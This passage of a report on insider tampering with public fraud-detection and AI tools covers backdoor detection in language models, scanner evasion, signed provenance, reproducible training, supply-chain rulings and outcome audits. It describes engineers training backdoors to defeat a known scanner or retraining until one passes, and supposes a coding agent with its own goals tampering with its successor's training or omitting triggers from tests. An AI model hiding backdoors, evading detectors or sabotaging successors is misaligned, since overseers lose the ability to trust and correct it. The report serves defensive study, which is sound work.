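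Reference models can mislead the auditor if the engineer trained the suspect model differently for innocent reasons. An early version of the method flagged two of six clean models because settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, differed from those of the reference models. After Khilar corrected for the overall size of the weight changes, the method produced no false alarms and still missed no backdoors. But with only six clean models, even a method with a true false alarm rate of 39 per cent would produce no false alarms about one time in 20.

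These results may not hold for larger models either. Khilar cites a different weight-reading method whose AUC fell from 1.00 in models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 in models with 7 billion. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Haselhorst and colleagues compare the models' internal activity instead. They start with a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and reads the ones where their internal activity differs most.

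One test model has a backdoor that makes it quote Voldemort when a user seems obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered the backdoor differed from ordinary ones by about 204 standard deviations. Prompts that almost triggered it differed by 3.7, which is more useful to an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. Across 518 groups of prompts, the ranking scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and a random order averages 0.18. Another model's backdoor required the user to both claim a federal job and ask for an opinion on policy. The ranking for that model scored 0.62, against 0.31 for a random order.

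The method produces a list of material for someone to read, and that person still has to recognise the problem. It also depends on having prompts close enough to the trigger. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about the backdoors, but the researchers specified a few groups of prompts near the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain similar prompts, which is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter but less so for a phrase known only to an engineer and his friends.

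Inspecting a model's internals doesn't always help. Sun and colleagues found that comparing a suspect model's internal activity with its base model's ranked the poisoned task among the top three in at most 29 of 108 models, while comparing the two models' next-word predictions did so in 73.

The agency can make a simpler comparison for a fraud model that scores rows of data. Suppose a second engineer trains a replacement on the same records, and the two models disagree about 2 per cent of claims. A firm with 200 claimants would normally have about four disagreements. If it had 40, all over claims that only the replacement flagged, the agency should examine them closely. This check would miss a trigger that nobody had used yet. It could also miss a fault caused by false labels, because both models would learn from them.

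### An engineer who can run the same test

Published detection rates mostly come from tests in which the attacker wasn't trying to defeat the scanner, but an engineer at the agency may know exactly which scanner the auditor will use. Khilar tested this situation by adding the statistic a detection method uses to the training process as a penalty, so the model learned to keep its backdoor while appearing normal to that method. The method then missed the trigger at every penalty strength, but the backdoor still worked every time and the model's ordinary accuracy didn't change.

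Haselhorst and colleagues report a better result for the defender. They trained a model to keep its internal activity close to a clean model's, and found that this training couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it. But they tested only one type of attack, and an engineer could try others.

An engineer may be able to get a backdoored model past a scanner without understanding how the scanner works. Microsoft's scanner sometimes found a backdoor in one model and missed the same backdoor in another that differed only in the random numbers used for training. If it misses 12 per cent of such models, an engineer who keeps retraining and scanning would need about eight attempts on average to get one through. Some models would be harder to get through than others, since the scanner found all 12 backdoored versions of one model.

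### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An auditor who finds a trigger may still be unable to remove the backdoor. Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, and the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch to French or German after a trigger. Certain patterns of internal activity identified the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Suppressing other patterns could prevent the switch.

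Further training doesn't reliably remove backdoors either. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier research in which standard safety training failed to remove them, and training against known attacks made them harder to detect.

An auditor may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model to screen returns. The model is 90 per cent accurate, but it secretly clears everyone on the supplier's list of favoured taxpayers. The paper compares its remedy to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

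The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program gives wrong answers to a random 15 per cent of sums, including 3 + 4. The user can avoid asking for 3 + 4 directly by picking a random number, such as 10, asking for 3 + 10 and 4 − 10, and then asking for the sum of the two results. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

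A similar method works for a fraud score if the correct score is close to a linear function, meaning that each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount for every unit. To score a claim x*, the auditor doesn't ask the model about x* at all. She chooses two other points, x and x′, on a straight line through it, at distances t and t′ in the same direction. If the model f gives them scores of f(x) and f(x′), she extends the line back to x*:

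estimated score = (t′ × f(x) − t × f(x′)) ÷ (t′ − t)

Suppose the points are at distances of 2 and 3 from x*, and the model scores them 0.50 and 0.35. The estimate for x* is (3 × 0.50 − 2 × 0.35) ÷ 1, or 0.80. If a backdoor makes the model score the claim itself at 0.10, the estimate doesn't change, because it uses only the scores of the other two points. The auditor repeats the calculation with other pairs of points and takes the median of the estimates.

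She chooses the points so that each one, on its own, is like a randomly selected ordinary claim. An attacker can't have corrupted the model's answers to many ordinary claims without making it noticeably less accurate, so its answers at most of her points will be sound. She can check the model's accuracy beforehand on a random sample of claims, if she knows the correct answers.

The proof guarantees that her estimate will almost always be within a chosen margin, δ, of the score a clean model would give, though the clean model could itself be wrong about the claim. The proof assumes that claims are spread evenly over the range of possible values, and that the suspect model's scores for most of them are accurate to within δ ÷ 20n, where n is the number of features. With 30 features and a margin of 0.05, that is about 0.00008. A second version of the method tolerates larger errors if the noise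 in the correct answers is harmless.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for "Fourier-heavy" functions, which include decision trees with only a few yes-or-no questions. Every result requires the correct answers to nearly follow such a simple pattern, whatever the suspect model's internal structure. Real benefit claims are unlikely to meet these conditions, because features such as rent and address are related and fraud can depend on complicated combinations of features. If fraud did follow such a simple pattern, the agency might do better to train its own model.

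### Why adding noise works only against small triggers

Averaging the model's answers over slightly altered copies of a claim can also disable some backdoors. Suppose a backdoor clears any claim whose rent ends in 37p. If the auditor varies the rent by up to £50 in either direction, nearly all the copies lose the trigger, and the answers to those copies outweigh the corrupted ones.

Averaging would fail if the model instead cleared every claim from the brother's firm with a rent between £600 and £900. The copies of a £750 claim would all have rents between £700 and £800, so the auditor would only be averaging wrong answers. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can corrupt everything close to a chosen input without noticeably reducing the model's overall accuracy. Their method avoids this weakness by querying the model at points across the whole range, not just near the claim.

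### What a clean scan means

Suppose an agency downloads a language model and assumes there is a 1 per cent chance that it contains a backdoor. It runs Microsoft's scanner, which finds nothing. If the scanner misses 5 in 41 backdoored models and passes every clean one, Bayes' rule gives

chance of a backdoor = (0.01 × 5/41) ÷ (0.01 × 5/41 + 0.99) ≈ 0.12%

The risk has fallen from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 810. But this assumes that any backdoor would be of the kind Microsoft tested. If some have no trigger phrase and the scanner finds none of those, as in the test on 18 models, a clean result is worth much less:

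| Backdoors the model might contain | Share the scanner would find | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| All have a trigger phrase | 88% | 0.12% (1 in 810) |
| Half have a trigger phrase | 44% | 0.56% (1 in 180) |
| None has a trigger phrase | 0% | 1% (1 in 100) |

The published rates are also uncertain. The detection rate was 36 out of 41, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 96 per cent, and the uncertainty is even greater because the 41 models were so alike. There were no false alarms among 13 clean models, but the underlying rate of false alarms could still be about 20 per cent.

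That second uncertainty matters if the scanner flags the model. With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the chance that a flagged model has a backdoor would be only about 15 per cent. But this scanner reports a suspected trigger with each flag, so the auditor can try the trigger in new prompts and see what the model does. She has no similar way to check a clean scan.

These calculations do not cover backdoors designed to defeat inspection. The undetectability theorem shows that no efficient scanner can find every backdoor, although Kaneko's argument suggests that those planted only through false labels are easier to uncover. A clean result may be no evidence that a model is free of backdoors if its engineer has already run the scanner himself.

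None of these studies tested a detection tool that an enforcement agency uses. Microsoft's scanner works only on models that generate text, so it can't check a fraud model that produces only a score, or software that matches faces. It also needs the model's files, so an agency that uses ChatGPT, as HHS does, would have to rely on the supplier to run the scanner.

Even a perfect scan of the model would miss faults elsewhere in the tool. Matsuoka (2026) argues in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that auditors should examine the whole system, because someone can put harmful instructions in an AI agent's memory, settings or plug-ins without changing its weights.

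The agency can conclude at most from a clean scan that the scanned file probably doesn't contain the kinds of backdoor the scanner is good at finding. If an engineer can replace that file after the scan, the agency can't be sure it is using the model it scanned.

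## Controls on engineers, suppliers and the software they build

The benefits agency needs to make sure that no one can change its detection tool alone. Most of the controls for this are older than machine learning, and banks use versions of them to prevent theft by staff.

### A request to change a threshold

An engineer at the agency asks to raise the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 for claimants whose employers use a particular payroll package. He says, believably, that the model misreads the package's files and raises false flags. Twelve employers with 3,000 claimants between them use the package, and he doesn't mention that one of the twelve is his brother's firm.

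If the engineer could change the threshold himself, the tool would almost stop flagging workers at all twelve firms, and he wouldn't have to explain why. Separation of duties prevents this. One team writes the tool, another decides on thresholds and exemptions, a third installs approved versions, and someone outside those teams measures its accuracy. The engineer can suggest a threshold, but his account doesn't let him set one.

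The arrangement slows routine work and needs more people. It fails if staff share passwords or if a senior manager can order an exception. Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. The agency could still allow emergency changes if its outside auditor automatically receives notice of each one.

The engineer's request therefore goes to a benefits manager. Two-person approval stops an insider who acts alone, but only if the second person has evidence that didn't come from the first. If the manager reads nothing except his explanation, she will probably agree. Instead, an analyst who doesn't work with him runs last year's claims through the tool at both settings and lists the flags that would disappear:

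| | Claimants | Flags lost | Real frauds among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brother's firm | 200 | 60 | 45 |
| Other eleven firms | 2,800 | 150 | 23 |

At the tool's usual rates, a firm with 200 claimants would have about 12 flags. Caseworkers found that three-quarters of the flags at this firm were correct, so the payroll package is a poor explanation for them. At the other firms about 15 per cent were correct, as elsewhere. The manager can refuse the request on these figures alone, without knowing about the engineer's brother.

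If the agency makes 300 changes a year and each review takes two hours, the reviews take about a third of one person's time. Reviewers may start approving everything out of habit, and two people can collude. An engineer could also split one suspicious change into several that look harmless. Exemptions need the same approval and an expiry date, so that they end unless someone makes the case for them again.

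Approving changes to training data is harder because nobody can read millions of records, and even a careful reader may not notice a poisoned one. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. A reviewer can more usefully check who changed which records and whether the case files support the new labels.

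### Logs the engineer can't edit

Suppose the engineer obtains an administrator's password after the refusal. He raises the threshold on a Friday, just before the tool scores his brother's workers, and lowers it on Monday. The manager sees the correct threshold whenever she checks. A log of every change would expose him, provided he can't edit it.

The agency can make editing obvious with a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing anything in the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same one. The logging program gives each new entry a hash that also depends on the one before:

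hashₙ = hash of (hashₙ₋₁ followed by entry n)

The agency emails the log's latest hash to its auditor each evening. If the engineer then deletes Friday's entry, every later hash changes and the log no longer matches what the auditor received. The emails cost almost nothing. The engineer could still remove, undetected, an entry made since the last email, so it may be worth sending one every few minutes.

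Engineers who run the logging program could keep a change out of the log, so somebody else has to run it and treat any gap as an incident. The log is also only useful if it is checked. A simple program can do this every night by comparing the day's entries with the approved requests, and it would find that Friday's change had no request.

### Signed provenance records

A provenance record lists hashes of the finished model and of the training data, code, settings and random numbers used to produce it. The people who approved the release sign the record digitally. Each time the tool starts, its computer recalculates the hashes of the model and settings, and loads only what matches the record.

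Signed records stop an insider from swapping the model or altering a setting after approval, and Banerjee and Aarne consider them the most promising defence against model swaps. They are less worried about crude edits to the weights, such as adding random noise, because developers who save regular snapshots and test each one would see errors jump. A small edit that affects ten claims wouldn't cause such a jump, but it would change the hash of the weights.

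Checking the hash of a fraud model of a few megabytes takes well under a second. For a 100-gigabyte language model, it can take several minutes on an ordinary processor, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025). Spoczynski and Melara, who work for the chipmaker Intel, propose calculating the hash on graphics processors, the chips that run large models. Their design splits the model into pieces, hashes each piece, and combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. After a small update, the computer recalculates only the hashes that depend on the changed piece.

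They also point out that if one processor checks the file and then sends it to another, an attacker may be able to alter it on the way. The hardware protection they proposed against this relied on features that weren't yet available when they wrote.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the person who approved a file understood what was in it. Spoczynski and Melara note that there is also no efficient way to tie a record of the training data cryptographically to the model. An engineer could list clean data in the record and train on something else. The surest way to detect this is to retrain the model on the listed data.

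### Why reading the source code isn't enough

The running program could contain a backdoor even if a second team read every line of the code before retraining the model and found nothing wrong. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

People write programs as source code, which a program called a compiler translates into instructions for the machine. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden rules. When it translated the program that checks passwords, it added a secret password that always worked. It also added both rules to every new copy of the compiler it translated.

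The attacker needs to write those rules into the compiler's source code only once and can delete them after translating it. The source code for the compiler and the password program is then clean, but every new compiler built with the compromised one still contains the rules. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

At the benefits agency, the software library that trains models poses a similar risk to the compiler. An altered copy on the engineer's computer could add a fault to every model it trains, even though his own code contains no fault.

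The computer scientist David Wheeler worked out diverse double-compiling, a test for Thompson's attack, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. The tester needs the suspect compiler, its source code and a second compiler from an unrelated supplier.

1. She uses T to translate s. The result, A₁, contains different instructions from A because T translates differently, but it should behave as s specifies.
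2. She uses A₁ to translate s again, which produces A₂.
3. She compares A₂ with A, bit by bit.

If A was built from s and contains no rules that aren't in s, A and A₂ are identical, because two compilers that behaved the same way translated the same source code. If A does contain such rules, A₂ won't, and the two files will differ. T only has to be free of hidden rules that affect this test, so an attacker would have to corrupt two unrelated compilers to avoid detection.

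Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small compiler with a deliberate backdoor, which the test exposed. A match shows only that the program corresponds to its source code. Somebody still has to read the source code, but after a match, reading it is a worthwhile check on the program.

### Rebuilding the model

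A second team at the agency can apply the same idea to the fraud model. Training is a calculation with recorded inputs:

model = Train(data, code, settings, random numbers)

The team retrains the model on its own computers from the inputs in the provenance record, then compares the hash of the result with the hash of the model in use. The hashes differ if somebody edited the weights, swapped the file or trained on unrecorded data. The team doesn't need to recognise a backdoor or know its trigger, so rebuilding would expose even the digital-signature backdoor described by Goldwasser and colleagues, if the engineer added it to the model outside the recorded code.

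A check by a second team wouldn't expose false labels in the recorded data, and it fails if the team copies the engineer's altered library. The team should instead build the same version of the library from its public source code, using tools it obtained separately.

An exact match is harder to achieve for a trained model than for ordinary software. The agency can store the random numbers used in training, for example to shuffle the records, but rounding causes more trouble. A computer that keeps about seven significant digits calculates 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 as 0, because rounding drops the 1 after the addition. If it does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. Graphics processors do thousands of additions at once and may combine the results in a different order each time. The resulting tiny differences can grow over millions of training steps, and using other chips or software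 versions adds more.

The team could accept a near match, but that would leave room for fraud. If two untampered rebuilds produce different flags for 0.1 per cent of claims, or 1,000 a year, an engineer who protects ten of his friends' claims could easily hide them among those 1,000.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way for a second team to repeat a training run on a different type of chip and get exactly the same model. The first team calculates with more digits than it needs and rounds the result after each step. When a number is so close to the rounding boundary that another chip might round it the other way, the first team records which way it rounded, and the second team rounds the same way. The method reproduced two neural networks exactly across three types of graphics processor. The larger network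 had 117 million parameters, far fewer than current language models have.

Rebuilding a model is easier for most benefits agencies, because boosted trees are usually small enough to train on an ordinary server in minutes or hours, with the software set to do its additions in a fixed order. The main requirement is time from staff who can follow the instructions without asking the engineer for help. An agency that buys a large language model can't realistically rebuild it and depends on the supplier's records.

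### Random numbers from someone else

If the backdoor is in the random numbers used in training, as in the white-box attack on random Fourier features, a second team that rebuilds the model with the recorded numbers will reproduce the backdoor exactly, so rebuilding will not reveal it.

The agency can prevent this by having the auditor choose the seed, a single random number from which a standard program generates all the others. The auditor supplies the seed only after the engineer has submitted hashes of the data, code and settings and so can no longer change them. The engineer then trains the model once, and the second team repeats the training to confirm that he used that seed. The second team also checks that the code uses the generated numbers directly, because a dishonest program could turn random numbers into patterned ones.

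Requiring an engineer to use a single random seed supplied by an auditor also stops the engineer from training model after model until one gets past a scanner. This takes almost no effort, but it fails if the auditor is working with the engineer. To guard against that, two people can each submit a sealed number and combine the numbers into a seed once both have committed. The seed is then unpredictable if at least one of them is honest.

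### Suppliers as insiders

A contractor that trains a model can do anything the agency's own engineer can, and the agency sees less of the contractor's work. Nevada's slot machine rules are a strict example of how to regulate such work. Under the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2023), anyone who writes code that determines wins and losses must hold a licence or work under contract to a licensed manufacturer. The definition includes random number generation and the functions that check whether the software is genuine.

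If the state finds a contractor unsuitable, manufacturers must immediately stop working with them. The state won't approve new machines that contain the contractor's code, and may withdraw its approval of old ones. Changing the share of bets that an electronic machine keeps normally requires approval. The benefits agency's threshold is a similar setting, but few agencies control such settings so strictly. Licensing is slow, can exclude small suppliers, and does little about corrupt inspectors such as Harris.

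In March 2026, the US Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, took a much broader approach by designating Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, a supply chain risk under two laws. The department had wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using it for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

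The department argued in a memo that the military would depend on a "black box" that might contain backdoors and that a hostile supplier could disable or alter during operations. It also complained that Anthropic wanted a say in operational decisions. An official later said that the company had offered exceptions to its bans only if the military phoned for permission. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the department's position, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for the people who rely on its product.

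Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for its public views. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which struck down one designation on 27 August as unlawful retaliation. The court found that once the department has a model, Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask. To change the model, the company has to train a new one, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before approving. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after the formal designation, a senior official was still telling Anthropic that a contract was "very close".

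A month later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The court held that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the defence secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The law covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory issue updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

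The judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions". But they said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law didn't cover a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

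Only the second designation is therefore in force. The department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant it.

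Neither case involved an actual backdoor. The appeals court's focus on what a supplier can do makes sense for security, because an agency can observe a supplier's access more easily than its motives. But almost every supplier of a trained model has the same power over the next version, so the agency gains little by checking only a supplier it distrusts. Testing before each release would probably reveal a model that openly refuses certain tasks, but could easily miss a backdoor. The benefits agency should require approval for every new version from every supplier and not let suppliers update a running tool remotely.

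### When an AI agent writes the code

Engineers increasingly have AI agents write their software. Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is self-reported, and the share at a benefits agency is probably much lower than at an AI company. But an agency may not know how its suppliers write their code.

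According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department said in the California case that the supply chain risk designation wouldn't stop contractors from using Claude to write software for national security systems. This left a gap in the government's position if it feared hidden sabotage, because any sabotage in the code would remain after Claude was removed.

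A coding agent has an insider's access, and its faults may come from its developer, from poisoned training data, or from instructions hidden in a file it reads. Banerjee and Aarne also consider whether an agent with its own goals could tamper with its successor's training. That would resemble Thompson's compiler, which passed its hidden rules on to each new copy. Unlike the compiler, a coding agent usually writes source code that people can read, so a careful reviewer might see the fault before anyone runs it.

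The agency should give each AI agent its own account, limit what it can change and log its work separately from the engineer's. Most importantly, the agency should count an engineer and the AI agents he instructs as one person when approving changes, because if he has one agent write a change and another approve it, no other person has checked it.

Tests are weaker evidence that a tool works when the same model writes both the tool and the tests. For example, a model might wrongly assume that the agency should spread quarterly wages evenly over the weeks, as Michigan did. If it writes code that does this and a test that expects the averaged figure, the code will pass. More tests from the same model may repeat the mistake. A compromised model can also leave the trigger out of the tests.

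A second model from another supplier may catch some of these faults, though both models could have learned the same mistakes from the same public code. It is safer for someone who knows the benefit rules to write the important tests before seeing the code. To test how the tool handles wages, she could describe a cook who worked for six weeks and then lost his job, and write down what the tool should conclude about each week. An engineer or an agent can help turn her examples into automated tests but shouldn't be able to change the expected answers.

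AI coding agents also produce code faster than people can check it. If the amount of code triples and the agency still has one reviewer, she has a third of the time for each line. The agency can limit the risk by keeping the code for thresholds, exemptions, labels and logs small and separate from the rest, and by requiring a person to read every change to it.

### What the rules require

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes duties on high-risk tools. These include tools that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. A model that selects benefit claims for review would probably count as high-risk. The high-risk category also includes many police tools, but according to the Act's preamble, tools for the administrative work of tax and customs authorities don't count as law enforcement tools.

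Developers of high-risk tools must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. They must keep the tool secure, with measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and evasion "where appropriate". The tool must log its activity automatically, and the people who oversee it must be able to understand its limits, override it and watch for automation bias.

The Act's general security duty refers to attacks by "unauthorised third parties", which doesn't obviously describe an engineer with a valid password. The Act also normally requires two people to confirm a face match before anyone acts on it, though countries can exempt the police. It has no such requirement for changing the threshold that produced the match.

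These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI used in areas such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. The impact assessment must include a review by someone in the agency who didn't help develop the tool. The memo doesn't exempt a tool just because a person makes the final decision, though an agency might argue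 that a flag is only a suggestion and so isn't a principal basis for the decision.

In a companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, OMB tells agencies to write contracts that let them keep testing a supplier's AI and that require notice before the supplier adds new AI features. M-26-04, from December 2025, adds rules on the accuracy and political neutrality of language models. But in January 2026, OMB issued M-26-05, which withdrew a requirement for software suppliers to attest that they develop their products securely. Each agency now decides whether to ask for this attestation.

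Much of the more detailed advice is voluntary. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes poisoning and evasion attacks and the limits of known defences. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in several countries, recommends hashes, digital signatures and a provenance log that people can add to but not alter. NIST's general catalogue of security controls has more legal force, because federal agencies must apply a set of its controls, chosen according to how much harm a failure could do.

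| Control | EU AI Act, for high-risk tools | US federal rules and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | Not specified | Required for moderate- and high-impact systems |
| Two-person approval of thresholds and exemptions | Not required | In NIST's catalogue, but optional |
| Logs the engineer can't edit | Logs required, but not this protection | Separate storage required for high-impact systems |
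| Signed provenance records | Documentation of data sources, without signatures | Recommended by CISA |
| Rebuilding by a second team | Not required | Not required |
| Random numbers from someone else | Not required | Not required |

An agency could therefore comply with all these rules and still let one engineer raise a threshold for his brother's firm. Only the last two controls in the table would reliably expose the most carefully hidden backdoors, and none of the rules requires them. Banerjee and Aarne observe that detailed guidance exists on preventing the theft of AI models but not on protecting them from tampering, and they want NIST to write the missing guidance.

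### What a small agency should do first

A town council with 20,000 claims and two engineers may reasonably object that it can't afford three separate teams and a second set of model builders. It doesn't need everything at once. Insiders are likely to choose the easiest route, so the council should close the easy routes first:

| Order | Control | Rough effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A benefits manager approves every change to thresholds and exemptions, and reads the current list weekly | An hour or two a week |
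| 2 | Logs and old versions of the tool go automatically to someone outside the engineering team | A few days to set up |
| 3 | The computer checks signed hashes before it loads the tool | A few days to set up |
| 4 | Someone outside the team supplies the seed, and a second engineer rebuilds each new model | About a week per model |
| 5 | An outside laboratory rebuilds the model with libraries it obtained itself | Several weeks, ideally shared between councils |

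The estimates are rough, but the first three items are mostly a matter of organisation. The manager can ask why an employer is on the exemption list without understanding machine learning. If the council can't do the first two, it shouldn't use a learned model to choose whom to investigate, because it would have no record of who had changed the tool.

Councils that buy the same product could pay for one laboratory to examine it, much as casinos in Nevada rely on registered testing laboratories. Sharing the cost makes the fifth item affordable, but one corrupt laboratory employee could then approve a faulty tool for every council. Each council should therefore keep its own copy of the provenance record so that it can ask a different laboratory to repeat the examination.

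## Checking outcomes without trusting the tool

If the laboratory that examines a council's fraud model is careless or corrupt, the council could end up with a compromised tool that carries a valid signature. The council may still discover the problem by checking what happened to the claims instead of inspecting the software. Many of the ideas for doing this come from elections, where the losing side has no reason to trust whoever made the voting machines.

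### Voting machines and paper ballots

Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, proposed a standard called software independence. A voting system meets it if an undetected change or error in its software can't cause an undetectable change or error in the result. The software may contain unknown faults, but any fault that changes the winner must be detectable by other means.

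A touch-screen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails this standard, because if it records a vote for the wrong candidate, a recount adds up the same wrong records. A system in which a scanner counts paper ballots passes, because officials can also count them by hand. Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems*, gives the principle as "Verify the election results, not the voting system".

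Rivest suggests imagining an attacker who can secretly replace any of the software in a voting system. If the attacker could then change the winner of an election without fear of detection, the system depends on its software. The invented benefits agency fails this test if it checks only the claims its tool flags. An engineer who replaced the tool could clear everyone at his brother's firm, and nobody would look at any evidence against them.

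Rivest also distinguishes systems that reveal a wrong result from those that let officials correct it without holding the election again. To be able to correct its mistakes, the agency needs to keep the original forms, payslips and employers' reports for every claim, flagged or not. If it finds a fault, it can use them to work out which claims to reassess.

### How a risk-limiting audit works

Paper ballots protect an election only if somebody checks them. Rivest counts a system as software-independent even when officials skip the audit, but he thinks audits should always be mandatory. A risk-limiting audit, which the statistician Philip Stark introduced in 2008, tells officials how many ballots to check to keep the chance of confirming a wrong result within a set limit.

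Suppose the scanners report that Adams beat Brown by 55 per cent to 45. The auditors start with the number 1 and draw paper ballots at random. For each Adams ballot they multiply the number by 1.1 (0.55 ÷ 0.50), and for each Brown ballot by 0.9 (0.45 ÷ 0.50). If the number reaches 10, they confirm the result. If it still hasn't after an agreed number of ballots, they count all the paper by hand.

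If Adams didn't win, at most half the ballots are his, so the average multiplier is at most (1.1 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 1. The number then doesn't tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten. Auditors who want to limit that chance to 5 per cent can wait for the number to reach 20.

When the reported shares are right, this takes about 470 ballots on average, whether 100,000 people voted or 10 million. A reported result of 51 to 49 takes about 11,600, because the multipliers are much closer to 1.

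The auditors also need to pick their sample at random, in a way no insider can predict. Colorado election officials roll ten-sided dice in public to produce the random seed for their audits. If an agency's own engineer wrote the program that picks the sample, that engineer could rig it, as Eddie Tipton did with the lottery software he wrote.

### What carries over to enforcement

A paper ballot is the definitive record of how someone voted, but an agency has to investigate a benefit claim to learn whether it's true. Even a full investigation can miss a good forgery.

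An election also has a single result, so 200 miscounted ballots don't matter if a candidate wins by 50,000 votes. Each benefit claim has its own result, so 200 wrongly cleared frauds are 200 wrong payments, and checking a sample can't guarantee catching them all. An agency can aim instead for a good chance of noticing any fault that affects many claims.

Another of Rivest's examples, which applies more directly, is that some polling stations keep only an electronic list of who voted. Even if the ballots are on paper, auditors there can't check whether the number of ballots is right without trusting the software that keeps the list. The benefits agency would have the same problem if its auditor asked the detection tool for a list of unflagged claims, because the engineer could have made the tool leave some off. The auditor should draw her sample from the bank's record of payments instead.

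### Random audits as a test for tampering

Random audits can measure how much fraud a tool misses, but they're much worse at catching a careful insider. With an uncompromised tool, 1,000 of the agency's 941,500 unflagged claims are fraudulent, or 0.106 per cent. If the engineer hides 200 frauds that the tool would have flagged, the rate rises only to 0.127 per cent, or 1,200 of 941,700 claims.

Suppose the agency accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing the rise. If it already knows the normal rate, p₀, and the rate after tampering is p₁, it needs a sample of

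n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The number 1.645 sets the false alarm rate at 5 per cent, and 0.842 sets the chance of detection at 80 per cent. With the agency's rates, this is

(1.645 × 0.0326 + 0.842 × 0.0357)² ÷ 0.000212² ≈ 155,000

An exact calculation gives a slightly larger sample, roughly 160,000, because the number of frauds must be a whole number. In a sample that large, the agency would expect to find about 170 frauds if nobody had tampered with the tool and 204 if the engineer had. At two hours each, the audits would take about 190 caseworkers a full year.

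The agency is also unlikely to know its normal rate that well. If it has to estimate the rate by auditing last year's claims, it needs about 320,000 audits for both last year and this year. Even then, a rise could mean that fraudsters had found a new method, not that anyone had tampered with the tool.

Larger schemes are far easier to notice:

| Frauds hidden by the insider | Fraud rate among unflagged claims | Audits needed |
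|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.112% | More than the agency has claims |
| 200 | 0.127% | About 160,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.212% | About 9,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.424% | About 1,600 |

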